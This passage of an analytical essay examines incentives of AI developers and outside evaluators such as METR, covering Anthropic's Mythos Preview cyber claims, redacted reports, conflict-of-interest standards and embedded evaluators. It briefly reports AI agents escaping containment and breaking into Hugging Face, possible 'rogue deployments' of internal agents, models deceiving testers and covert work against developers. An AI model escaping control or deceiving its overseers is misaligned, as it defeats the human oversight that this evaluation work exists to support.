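There is also evidence that Anthropic made an honest mistake. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Neither had a product to defend, though they also lacked Anthropic's internal data, which makes their mistake easier to excuse. Anthropic also invited METR to test its claim, which would have been odd if it mainly wanted to hide the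 answer.

The rest of the August report suggests that Anthropic doesn't suppress all bad news. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed that a filter against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for 11 months. In another commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi gave the company credit for revealing alarming things it didn't have to, provided it hadn't silently left out the worst.

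### Mythos Preview and the charge of marketing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, which would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The first members of this programme, Project Glasswing, included Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*.

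Decision-makers reacted quickly. German banks consulted the authorities about the risks, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action.

Sceptics suspected that Anthropic's warning about Mythos was an advertisement. A commentator quoted by Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, complained that Anthropic was describing a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate, and thought the company was "planting seeds in the hype garden". The suspicion is reasonable, because a firm that sells AI to businesses benefits if they believe its model can do what elite hackers do, and a waiting list can make a product more attractive. But the warning also cost Anthropic money, since it gave up sales by restricting the model and committed up to $100 million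 in usage credits to Project Glasswing. Outsiders can't tell whether the publicity was worth more than that.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, soon ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps, in a field that was already advancing rapidly. But AISI couldn't determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported. METR tested an early version and estimated that it could complete half of tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The interval is wide enough to include both a modest advance and an enormous one, so the estimate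 could neither confirm nor refute the claim of exaggeration.

The most thorough check was Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), which separated finding software flaws from exploiting flaws that had already been found. An attacker needs both skills, and Anthropic had claimed them together.

Epoch AI combined about 15 tests of exploitation into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about 7 months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some of the evidence came from tests that Anthropic didn't run, including one of AISI's simulated networks, where Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and no other model had completed it. But Anthropic supplied other scores, including a perfect one on its own test of exploiting financial software, so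 the check wasn't fully independent.

The evidence about finding flaws was weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a huge amount of searching, and an organisation that searches three and a half times as hard may find three and a half times as many flaws with the same model it used before.

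Two cases suggested that earlier systems were already good at finding software flaws. AISLE, a security startup, said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. However, recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines, and AISLE sells its own flaw-finding software. The case of curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, is more persuasive. Its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and made four false reports, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

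Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a clear advance in exploitation, and that its advantage in finding flaws probably lay in fewer false reports and better judgement about which flaws mattered. This supports Anthropic's alarm about exploitation but leaves its alarm about finding flaws unproven. The announcement may still have been marketing, since a company can advertise with a true claim, but a regulator who dismissed it because it was good for business would have missed a real change. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, who had earlier publicised the alarm in a video, put the odds that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50/50, which seems about right for the claim about both skills together.

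Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview looked exaggerated next to the first outside results, partly because the outsiders had worse evidence. Several had found the model no better than GPT-5.5, but they relied on scores from an early version or on tests where both models scored near the maximum. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

### Telling motive from error

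Poor methods, haste and secrecy can each produce a gap between a developer's report and an outside check, so a gap alone is weak evidence that the developer slanted its report on purpose. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer deliberately slants its reports. If a slanted report would differ noticeably from an outside check 80% of the time, and an honest but hurried report would do so 60% of the time, finding a gap raises that chance only to 57%.

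Haste can itself result from incentives, though. A company decides how many days to spend on testing, and if it has a launch date to meet, it may allow too few without anyone wanting a wrong answer. Likewise, the forensic experts who favoured the side that hired them may have believed every score they gave. So the company's interests may have influenced the evaluators even if they all acted in good faith.

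Better evidence would come from comparing how a company tests its models when a high score helps it and when a high score hurts it. If a developer gives a model ten attempts and the best available tools for the results in its launch announcement, but one attempt and basic tools for similar tasks in its danger tests, lack of skill can't explain the difference. Allowing only one attempt in both would point to habit. Scores that are too low are less useful as evidence of motive, since weak elicitation can only make a model look less capable, whatever the tester wants.

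A company that wants the truth should be as ready to recheck and correct surprisingly reassuring results as surprisingly alarming ones. Anthropic did not meet this standard when it followed up with five worried employees and none of the others. DeepMind's recalculation did meet it, since the correction made the company's own model look more capable of AI research.

Changes to thresholds can also reveal a developer's motive if they tend to come when a model gets close. Anthropic had revised its novel-weapons threshold in May, and its August report also listed an updated threshold for automated AI research. A similar dispute arose in May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 under its "ASL-3" protections because the model might help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic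 is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company called the 2023 policy outdated and said that its current one included thresholds for ASL-4, but these lacked the detailed warning signs it had originally promised.

Developers may have an innocent reason for changing thresholds, since people learn what a threshold should measure only when models come near it. If that is the reason, some revisions should make thresholds easier to cross and others harder. If nearly all of them let the next model through, a self-interested motive is much more likely.

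Comparing the private and public versions of a report can rule out ignorance as the reason for an omission, as it did in August. A reviewer with access to both versions could then check whether the company was protecting confidential information or trying to make the report less alarming. The reviewer would look at whether the redacted passages were more alarming than the published ones, and whether the company also removed reassuring details that would help a competitor. This check would work less well for information about weapons, because the passages most useful to an attacker are bound to be alarming.

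Self-interest explains the two 2026 cases only slightly better than honesty does. Anthropic understated a danger that would have obliged it to tighten its security, and loudly announced one that also showed off its product. But the cyber alarm was largely correct, and the understatement concerned a quantity that Anthropic's staff found hard to measure. A better test would be a clear result that was bad for the company however it was presented, such as a dangerous ability that customers don't want and that would delay a launch.

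## Outside evaluators: money, access, redaction and staff ties

Outsiders can compare the private and public versions of a company's report only if the company gives them access, and most of them hope to get access again.

METR depends on this kind of permission for much of its work. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with confidential information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. METR raised this alarm even though it will need the four companies' cooperation again. Its dependence on access may still affect how it words such alarms and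 how much of the evidence readers see.

### Money and access

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take gifts from employees of the leading ones. Its funding comes from donations by foundations, individuals and Britain's AISI, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It does accept a lot of free tokens, which let it run developers' models without paying, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

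In the six months to August 2026, donors promised METR about $71 million, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC (2026). With that money, METR could probably pay for tokens if a developer stopped providing them for free. It can't buy access to unreleased models or internal records, so controlling that access gives developers much more power over METR than free tokens do.

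Some critics worry more about METR's donors. In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR ultimately relies on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who holds a stake in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without checking it. Moskovitz and his wife had moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle, which Forbes valued at $500 million in November 2025. Bass argues that foundations linked to the couple support METR. Moskovitz answered that the shares bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of those foundations, said it hadn't received the shares. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, the other foundation, appears on METR's published list of supporters, but the list isn't complete.

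If Bass is right about METR's funding, some of its donors have a financial interest in good news about Anthropic. METR's reviews don't fit well with his other claim, that they are curiously positive. In May, for example, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

METR's right to publish has grown. It tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that nobody should regard that work as an audit. By June 2026 METR could publish an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post first (METR, 2026). Lawyers have an obvious reason to check for trade secrets, but requiring approval from communications staff is harder to justify on grounds of secrecy because their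 job is to look after the company's image.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of particular models, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and test without the developer's permission.

The best evidence that access affects what evaluators write comes from an investigation of OpenAI, described in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. In July 2026 the company's agents escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examine its records. A planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits, and the researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public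 information from their report. The researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed.

METR and Redwood stood by their findings, but acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This worry shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Even an evaluator who cares only about informing the public could reason this way. Suppose blunter wording would make the report a tenth more useful, but would lower the chance of an invitation after each of the next five incidents from 90% to 85%. The evaluator would gain a tenth of a report's value but lose, on average, a quarter of a report (five times 5%), so it would soften the wording. Readers who know this can assume that the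 tone is a little too mild, but they can't tell which sentences the researchers softened.

Evaluators also have some incentive to be strict. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives fostering trust as one purpose of outside assessments, and an evaluator with a reputation for leniency can't foster much trust. Developers under political pressure may therefore need METR's approval more than METR needs any one developer.

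Lack of time also limited the Hugging Face investigation. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, even though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a person's (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). If an investigation misses something for this reason, readers could easily mistake the omission for a favour to the company.

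### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR had far better access when it assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, in a report published on 5 November 2026. Over about 11 weeks, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, internal surveys and records of how much staff spent on AI agents. According to thezvi, it also interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of subjects, excluding the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration met METR frequently and collected data for it. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive.

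In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report of roughly 100 pages, and it redacted heavily. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions, and could reveal that Anthropic had redacted the report and that important findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of its summary, mentions a table of the main evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

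Readers can check some of the conclusions much better than others.

| METR's conclusion | What a reader can check | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Released models, by testing them | Scores of unreleased models |
| Faster growth in training compute didn't cause this | Rough outside estimates of compute | Anthropic's own compute figures |
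| AI assistance probably caused most of it | Published averages of what staff reported | Internal analyses and full interviews |
| No significant bottleneck is visible for the next 12 months | Very little | The redacted analysis of bottlenecks |

Even the first conclusion depends heavily on private data. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that capabilities had jumped once, with Mythos, and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. The scores of unreleased models rule this out. The need to trust this private data may be partly temporary, because outsiders can test those models if Anthropic releases them.

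The staff surveys don't settle much either. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Suppose they are right about a share *f* of the research work, and AI doesn't help with the rest. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/12)

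The acceleration is 1.3 if AI helps with 25% of the work, 2 if it helps with 55% and 3 if it helps with 73%. METR said that it wouldn't be surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3 or 3, so even readers who believe the staff's answers can't use them to narrow the range.

Readers have the least evidence for the finding about bottlenecks, which is the most important one for predicting what happens next. METR changed its mind several times about particular bottlenecks as it received more detailed information. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some internal disagreements, and that the redactions limited how the team could communicate more detailed estimates.

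Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in the statement quoted by ETV Bharat, saying that METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions. That is believable, but the evidence that would best show whether the acceleration will continue is also what a competitor would most want. An honest company would therefore redact many of the same passages as one with something to hide.

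McCandlish's agreement with many of METR's conclusions is some evidence for them, but it would be stronger evidence if fast progress were clearly bad for Anthropic. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and some investors would have been pleased to hear that Claude was helping to double the pace of its research. But the finding was also awkward for Anthropic, because its chief executive had called in September for a slowdown.

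### Staff ties and the AEF-1 standard

One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during that assessment. METR disclosed this, but answered "No" to a standard question about whether evaluation staff were working for the company at the same time. The question comes from AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluation written by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt AEF-1.

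In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the question leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and job offers, whereas the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, contributed to the system card for GPT-4o and later co-wrote an evaluation of that model for Transluce. A METR employee who had recently left OpenAI also worked on the Frontier Risk Report, and the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention that person's former job at OpenAI.

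Past and future jobs create different incentives. An evaluator who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to please it. A former OpenAI employee may feel loyal to the company or may have left over a disagreement, so even readers who knew about the job wouldn't know which way to correct for it.

Another gap in AEF-1 is that it bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but any influence it had would push Goodfire towards more alarming findings about OpenAI.

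Bak-Coleman's criticism is stronger against the checklist than against the standard as a whole. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, and he knew about the job talks because METR had disclosed them. But a busy official is more likely to read the checklist's reassuring answers than the disclosures behind them.

Bak-Coleman had already attacked the Forum's funding and staffing in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, published a few days earlier. He traced money from billionaires who invest in AI companies, through charities, to evaluators, and described staff moving between all three. People involved with the Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1, which led to the second post. Under METR's own policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman thinks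 many people would, and compares the Forum's members to environmental groups funded by oil money.

He doesn't identify an evaluation that came out wrong because of these ties, and the comparison with oil goes too far when applied to donors who have no stake in an AI company. Still, evaluators who share donors and former employers may also share assumptions about the danger, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

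### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Within days, AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what such "embedded" evaluators would need. Under its terms, evaluators would have editorial control and no reward that depends on their findings. They would come from several organisations with different views, have the same access as highly privileged employees, and be protected from retaliation. Companies could still redact sensitive material, but only for a limited time and for a short list of reasons. More than 200 researchers had signed the letter by October, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

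The companies at first wanted much more control. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. One proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but each evaluator would depend more on a single developer.

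Ten days later Anthropic announced terms for METR that were fairly close to the letter's (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public.

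Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators on the lowest need its approval to publish anything. SecureBio is on that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication after the review. That may be a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to please the company it is reviewing, even if Anthropic doesn't intend any pressure.

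OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that the company can often approve individual members of the evaluators' teams and choose which staff the evaluators talk to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

Who chooses the interviewees matters a lot. Suppose one in ten of the relevant employees knows about a problem. An evaluator who interviewed 15 of them at random would have a 79% chance of reaching at least one who knew. A company that picked the 15 could reduce that chance to zero by leaving out everyone who knew, without asking anyone to lie.

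Apollo's terms deal with part of this. It will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports on whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers then know that something is missing and who withheld it, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often. But this safeguard covers only the questions Apollo knows to ask. Thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but argues that the agreements give less access than OpenAI's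 chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

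Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but only verbally and without details. He replied that "talking to METR was my job", and said he believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

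OpenAI gave a different account in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in a public letter. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it remained committed to outside assessors.

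Outsiders can't tell which account is right because OpenAI hasn't published the evidence from its investigation. The two accounts may overlap, since evaluators often need details that the company considers sensitive. Either way, other employees could reasonably become more careful about talking to outsiders. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Nervous employees are less likely to mention gaps like the one in the Hugging Face case, where the researchers had to discover for themselves that their transcripts were incomplete.

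The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. So far it hasn't. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which its staff and Redwood's found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the November agreements followed. But continued access doesn't show that OpenAI's employees talk as freely as before. A written rule about what they may tell an evaluator would help more than a general promise that the company welcomes debate.

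### Rewards for alarm

Dependence on developers mostly pushes evaluators towards reassurance. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, Leicht argues that other incentives push them towards drama. He says frightening new abilities get attention from the media, founders and social media, so evaluators have a reason to look for such abilities and emphasise the ones they find.

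He thinks headlines also leave out how often a model does something. A model that deceives people in 1% of tests gets almost the same headline as one that does so in 50%. A reader who sees only the headline and considers both rates equally likely should expect about 25%, which is far too high for the first model and half the true rate for the second.

Leicht suggests that alarm can be good advertising for developers, and that they encourage it through the access they give evaluators and the results they feature in system cards. If he is right, an evaluator can please a developer by reporting results that alarm the public.

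He also says that the same donors often fund both evaluators and the policy groups that want governments to require evaluations, so opponents can portray the whole effort as self-serving. His point is mainly about political credibility, but a donor who worries about AI might also be more impressed by a worrying result.

Leicht's evidence is thin. He describes incentives and gives some examples, but doesn't compare the findings that evaluators publicised with those they left in an appendix. The growth in METR's funding fits his argument, since it came in a year of alarming reports, but donors may simply have seen more need for METR's work. There is also evidence against him. METR agreed with Anthropic in May that the risk from automated research was very low, and its team had not expected the acceleration it later found. An organisation that was always looking for drama would probably have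 erred towards alarm.

He also thinks evaluators benefit from raising alarm only up to a point. If they keep publishing frightening results and developers keep releasing the models without visible harm, people will accuse the evaluators of raising false alarms. He proposes that each evaluation lead to a clear recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to release without limits, and state whether the concern is about the current model or future ones. This would make exaggeration easier to catch, because an evaluator who called a model terrifying would have to recommend restricting it or explain why not.

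### Which remedy removes which incentive

The proposed remedies deal with different kinds of dependence, and most of them do little about access.

| Remedy | Incentive it removes | Incentives it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled or government funding | Fear that the developer will stop paying | Need for access, and the wishes of the new payer |
| A public body appoints the evaluator | Need to be the developer's choice | Need for cooperation during the test, and hope of a later job |
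| Disclosure of conflicts | Very little by itself | Nearly all, though readers know more |
| Cooling-off period | Hope of a job soon after the report | Future access, donors and friendships |
| Several evaluators with differing views | Temptation to leave out what another will report | Shared leanings and shared need for access |

Pooled funding would affect some evaluators much more than others. Anthropic pays directly for the work of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Faculty would then have less reason to please Anthropic. METR takes no payment for its assessments, so pooled funding would mainly help protect its income if its donors lost interest or disliked a reassuring result.

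Public appointment of evaluators could do more, as it did for pollution auditors in Gujarat, but current proposals don't necessarily include it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have the government license "independent verification organisations" to test whether companies meet safety criteria. California has already passed a law setting up a framework for them. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom developed the idea, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might start rubber-stamping reports to keep AI companies' business. Licensing would let the government exclude incompetent evaluators and punish the worst behaviour, but if companies still choose and pay their evaluators, the lenient ones will probably get more work.

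Disclosure is easy and should happen anyway, but it backfired in the experiment with coin jars, and METR's readers can't tell how much to adjust for the job talks. A ban on negotiating for a job during an evaluation, and for a year or so afterwards, would remove the incentive, which disclosure leaves in place. Excluding former employees would do more harm, because these people know where to look and the field is small. METR, for example, has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

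Evaluators can check each other's work only if they examine the same evidence. METR's and Apollo's work at OpenAI partly overlaps, since both look at alignment and monitoring. The other two evaluators' work overlaps less. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, while Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. If Goodfire left something out, the others might have no way of knowing. Four evaluators who disagree about AI risk would also be more useful than four who share donors and assumptions.

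Evaluators would stop depending on developers for access only if someone else decided what they could see and publish. A law could guarantee access to certain records after a serious incident and let an official with no stake in the company rule on disputed redactions. In the meantime, thezvi has endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version of METR's report on Anthropic. Legislators could then read the evidence about bottlenecks without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

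## Counts across many reports and designs for measuring the effect directly

Even if Congress obtained METR's full report on Anthropic, the evidence would matter only if someone acted on it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for such action across the whole field. Their counts can't separate the effect of evaluators' incentives from the other factors that influence whether companies respond. Separating them would take experiments, some of which would be cheap.

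### How often companies responded

Casper and colleagues gathered 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models. In 211 cases, tests found something adverse about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

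Of the 179 findings that met preset criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) received no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

The study counts a response only if the company took a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, described the step publicly, and explicitly credited the finding. Requiring credit excludes changes that companies were going to make anyway. But it also excludes fixes that companies made without mentioning the evaluator, so the count probably understates how often companies act.

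Timing may also lower the count. A company had about three months to respond to an August 2026 report before the study came out. If an evaluator warned a developer privately and the developer fixed the problem at once, the finding may never have appeared in a public report.

### Reasons for a missing response

The company may have had good reason to ignore a weak report. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of a test. But developers usually decide how much access evaluators get, so a developer can cause the weakness it later gives as its reason for ignoring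 the report.

A developer may also ignore a correct warning if it thinks the evaluator exaggerates to get attention or suspects that the test set-up is outdated. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots.

Developers may also fix problems privately. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes public reporting on outside audits as inconsistent and notes that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms. A developer that says so little about who tested its model is unlikely to credit a safeguard to a particular finding.

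Finally, the company may not want to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. All twelve scored 0% on letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. The paper predates Anthropic's October 2026 terms with METR, and a missing promise is only weak evidence of how a company would treat an unwelcome finding.

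Very different mixtures of these explanations could produce the 86% figure. Suppose every finding is correct, and companies ignore 86% of them but publicly credit the evaluator whenever they act on one. Then 86% of findings get no visible response. The figure would be the same if half the findings were false alarms and companies fixed every real problem, but publicly credited the evaluator for only 28% of the fixes, or 14% of all findings.

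*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a procedure that would help tell these cases apart. Companies would have a defined opportunity to respond to the final findings, either by correcting the problem or by disputing the finding with reasons, so they would have little excuse for ignoring one. Technical disputes would go to a skilled panel that took no part in the original evaluation and was paid from a protected reserve. The oversight body would receive the full report, including confidential material, and could see which problems the company had fixed and which findings the panel had rejected.

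Comparing response rates between evaluators with different funders would be less useful. An evaluator on good terms with a developer can report problems privately and see them fixed before publication. Its published findings may then be mostly those the developer refused to act on, giving it a low response rate even though the developer listens to it more than to any other evaluator.

### What reports disclose about evaluators

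Readers could correct for an evaluator's incentives more easily if reports described those incentives. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, checked 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. They gave each report 0, 1 or 2 for how fully it covered nine kinds of information.

| Information | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
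| What the evaluator tested | 1.25 |
| How the evaluator tested it | 1.15 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection, payment and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

Seven of the 20 reports specified the access, computing power or time that evaluators had. Only three, all of them developers' own reports, gave any details of the evaluators' contracts, their conflicts of interest or how the developer chose them. Those details mostly concerned people hired to provide human scores for comparison. None of the seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes gave any such details.

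The scores measure disclosure only, so an evaluator that had no conflicts but didn't say so would also get a zero. The sample is small and predates the AEF-1 standard, which now calls for evaluators to address some of these matters. The rules in force at the time did little to encourage disclosure. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight required or recommended reporting on selection, payment and conflicts, and two on access. Experts they interviewed said policymakers often read evaluation reports only at a high level, so they might miss a disclosure deep in an appendix.

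Missing technical details also make results harder to check. In EvalEval's *A reporting layer*, a database of 134,652 test scores, 78% of the scores lack at least one set-up detail needed to repeat the test. Most are ordinary benchmark scores, but anyone re-checking a dangerous-capability test would face the same problem.

People who study evaluators can have leanings too. Casper co-wrote the Belfer study, *Audit Cards* and the paper by Charnock and colleagues, all of which call for changes to outside evaluation. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a survey of 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources, discloses that some of its authors had worked on models or evaluations in the sample. Neither fact makes the counts wrong, but a second team could check them by coding a sample of the same reports without knowing the first team's answers.

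### Several evaluators and one model

A direct way to study leanings is to record how strongly each of several evaluators favours restrictions, then give them all the same model, access and deadline. This would measure how much their conclusions differ and whether the differences follow their leanings. It wouldn't detect a leaning that they all share.

The main confounder is that evaluators with different leanings may also differ in skill, training and methods. Social scientists faced this problem in an experiment where 71 research teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022) found no significant link between these results and the researchers' characteristics, including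 their earlier views.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the experiment and did find a link between teams' ideology and their results. The original analysis had controlled for each team's choice of methods, but they argued that ideology affects the results through this choice. Without those controls, pro-immigration teams got more positive estimates than anti-immigration teams, and five research design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the difference.

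Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reported that a coding error had in effect excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results went against the hypothesis. When they corrected the error, the link was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, rejected the criticism.

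Both results are weak evidence. Only nine of the 71 teams were anti-immigration, so a few teams could change the answer, and the teams' leanings were not randomly assigned. A study of AI evaluators would probably include far fewer than 71 organisations and have the same difficulty separating their leanings from their methods.

### Assigning the leaning at random

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, avoided this difficulty by using AI agents as the analysts. They gave each agent a short statement of belief, such as one for or against immigration, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. They ran 20 agents for each belief on each of four questions.

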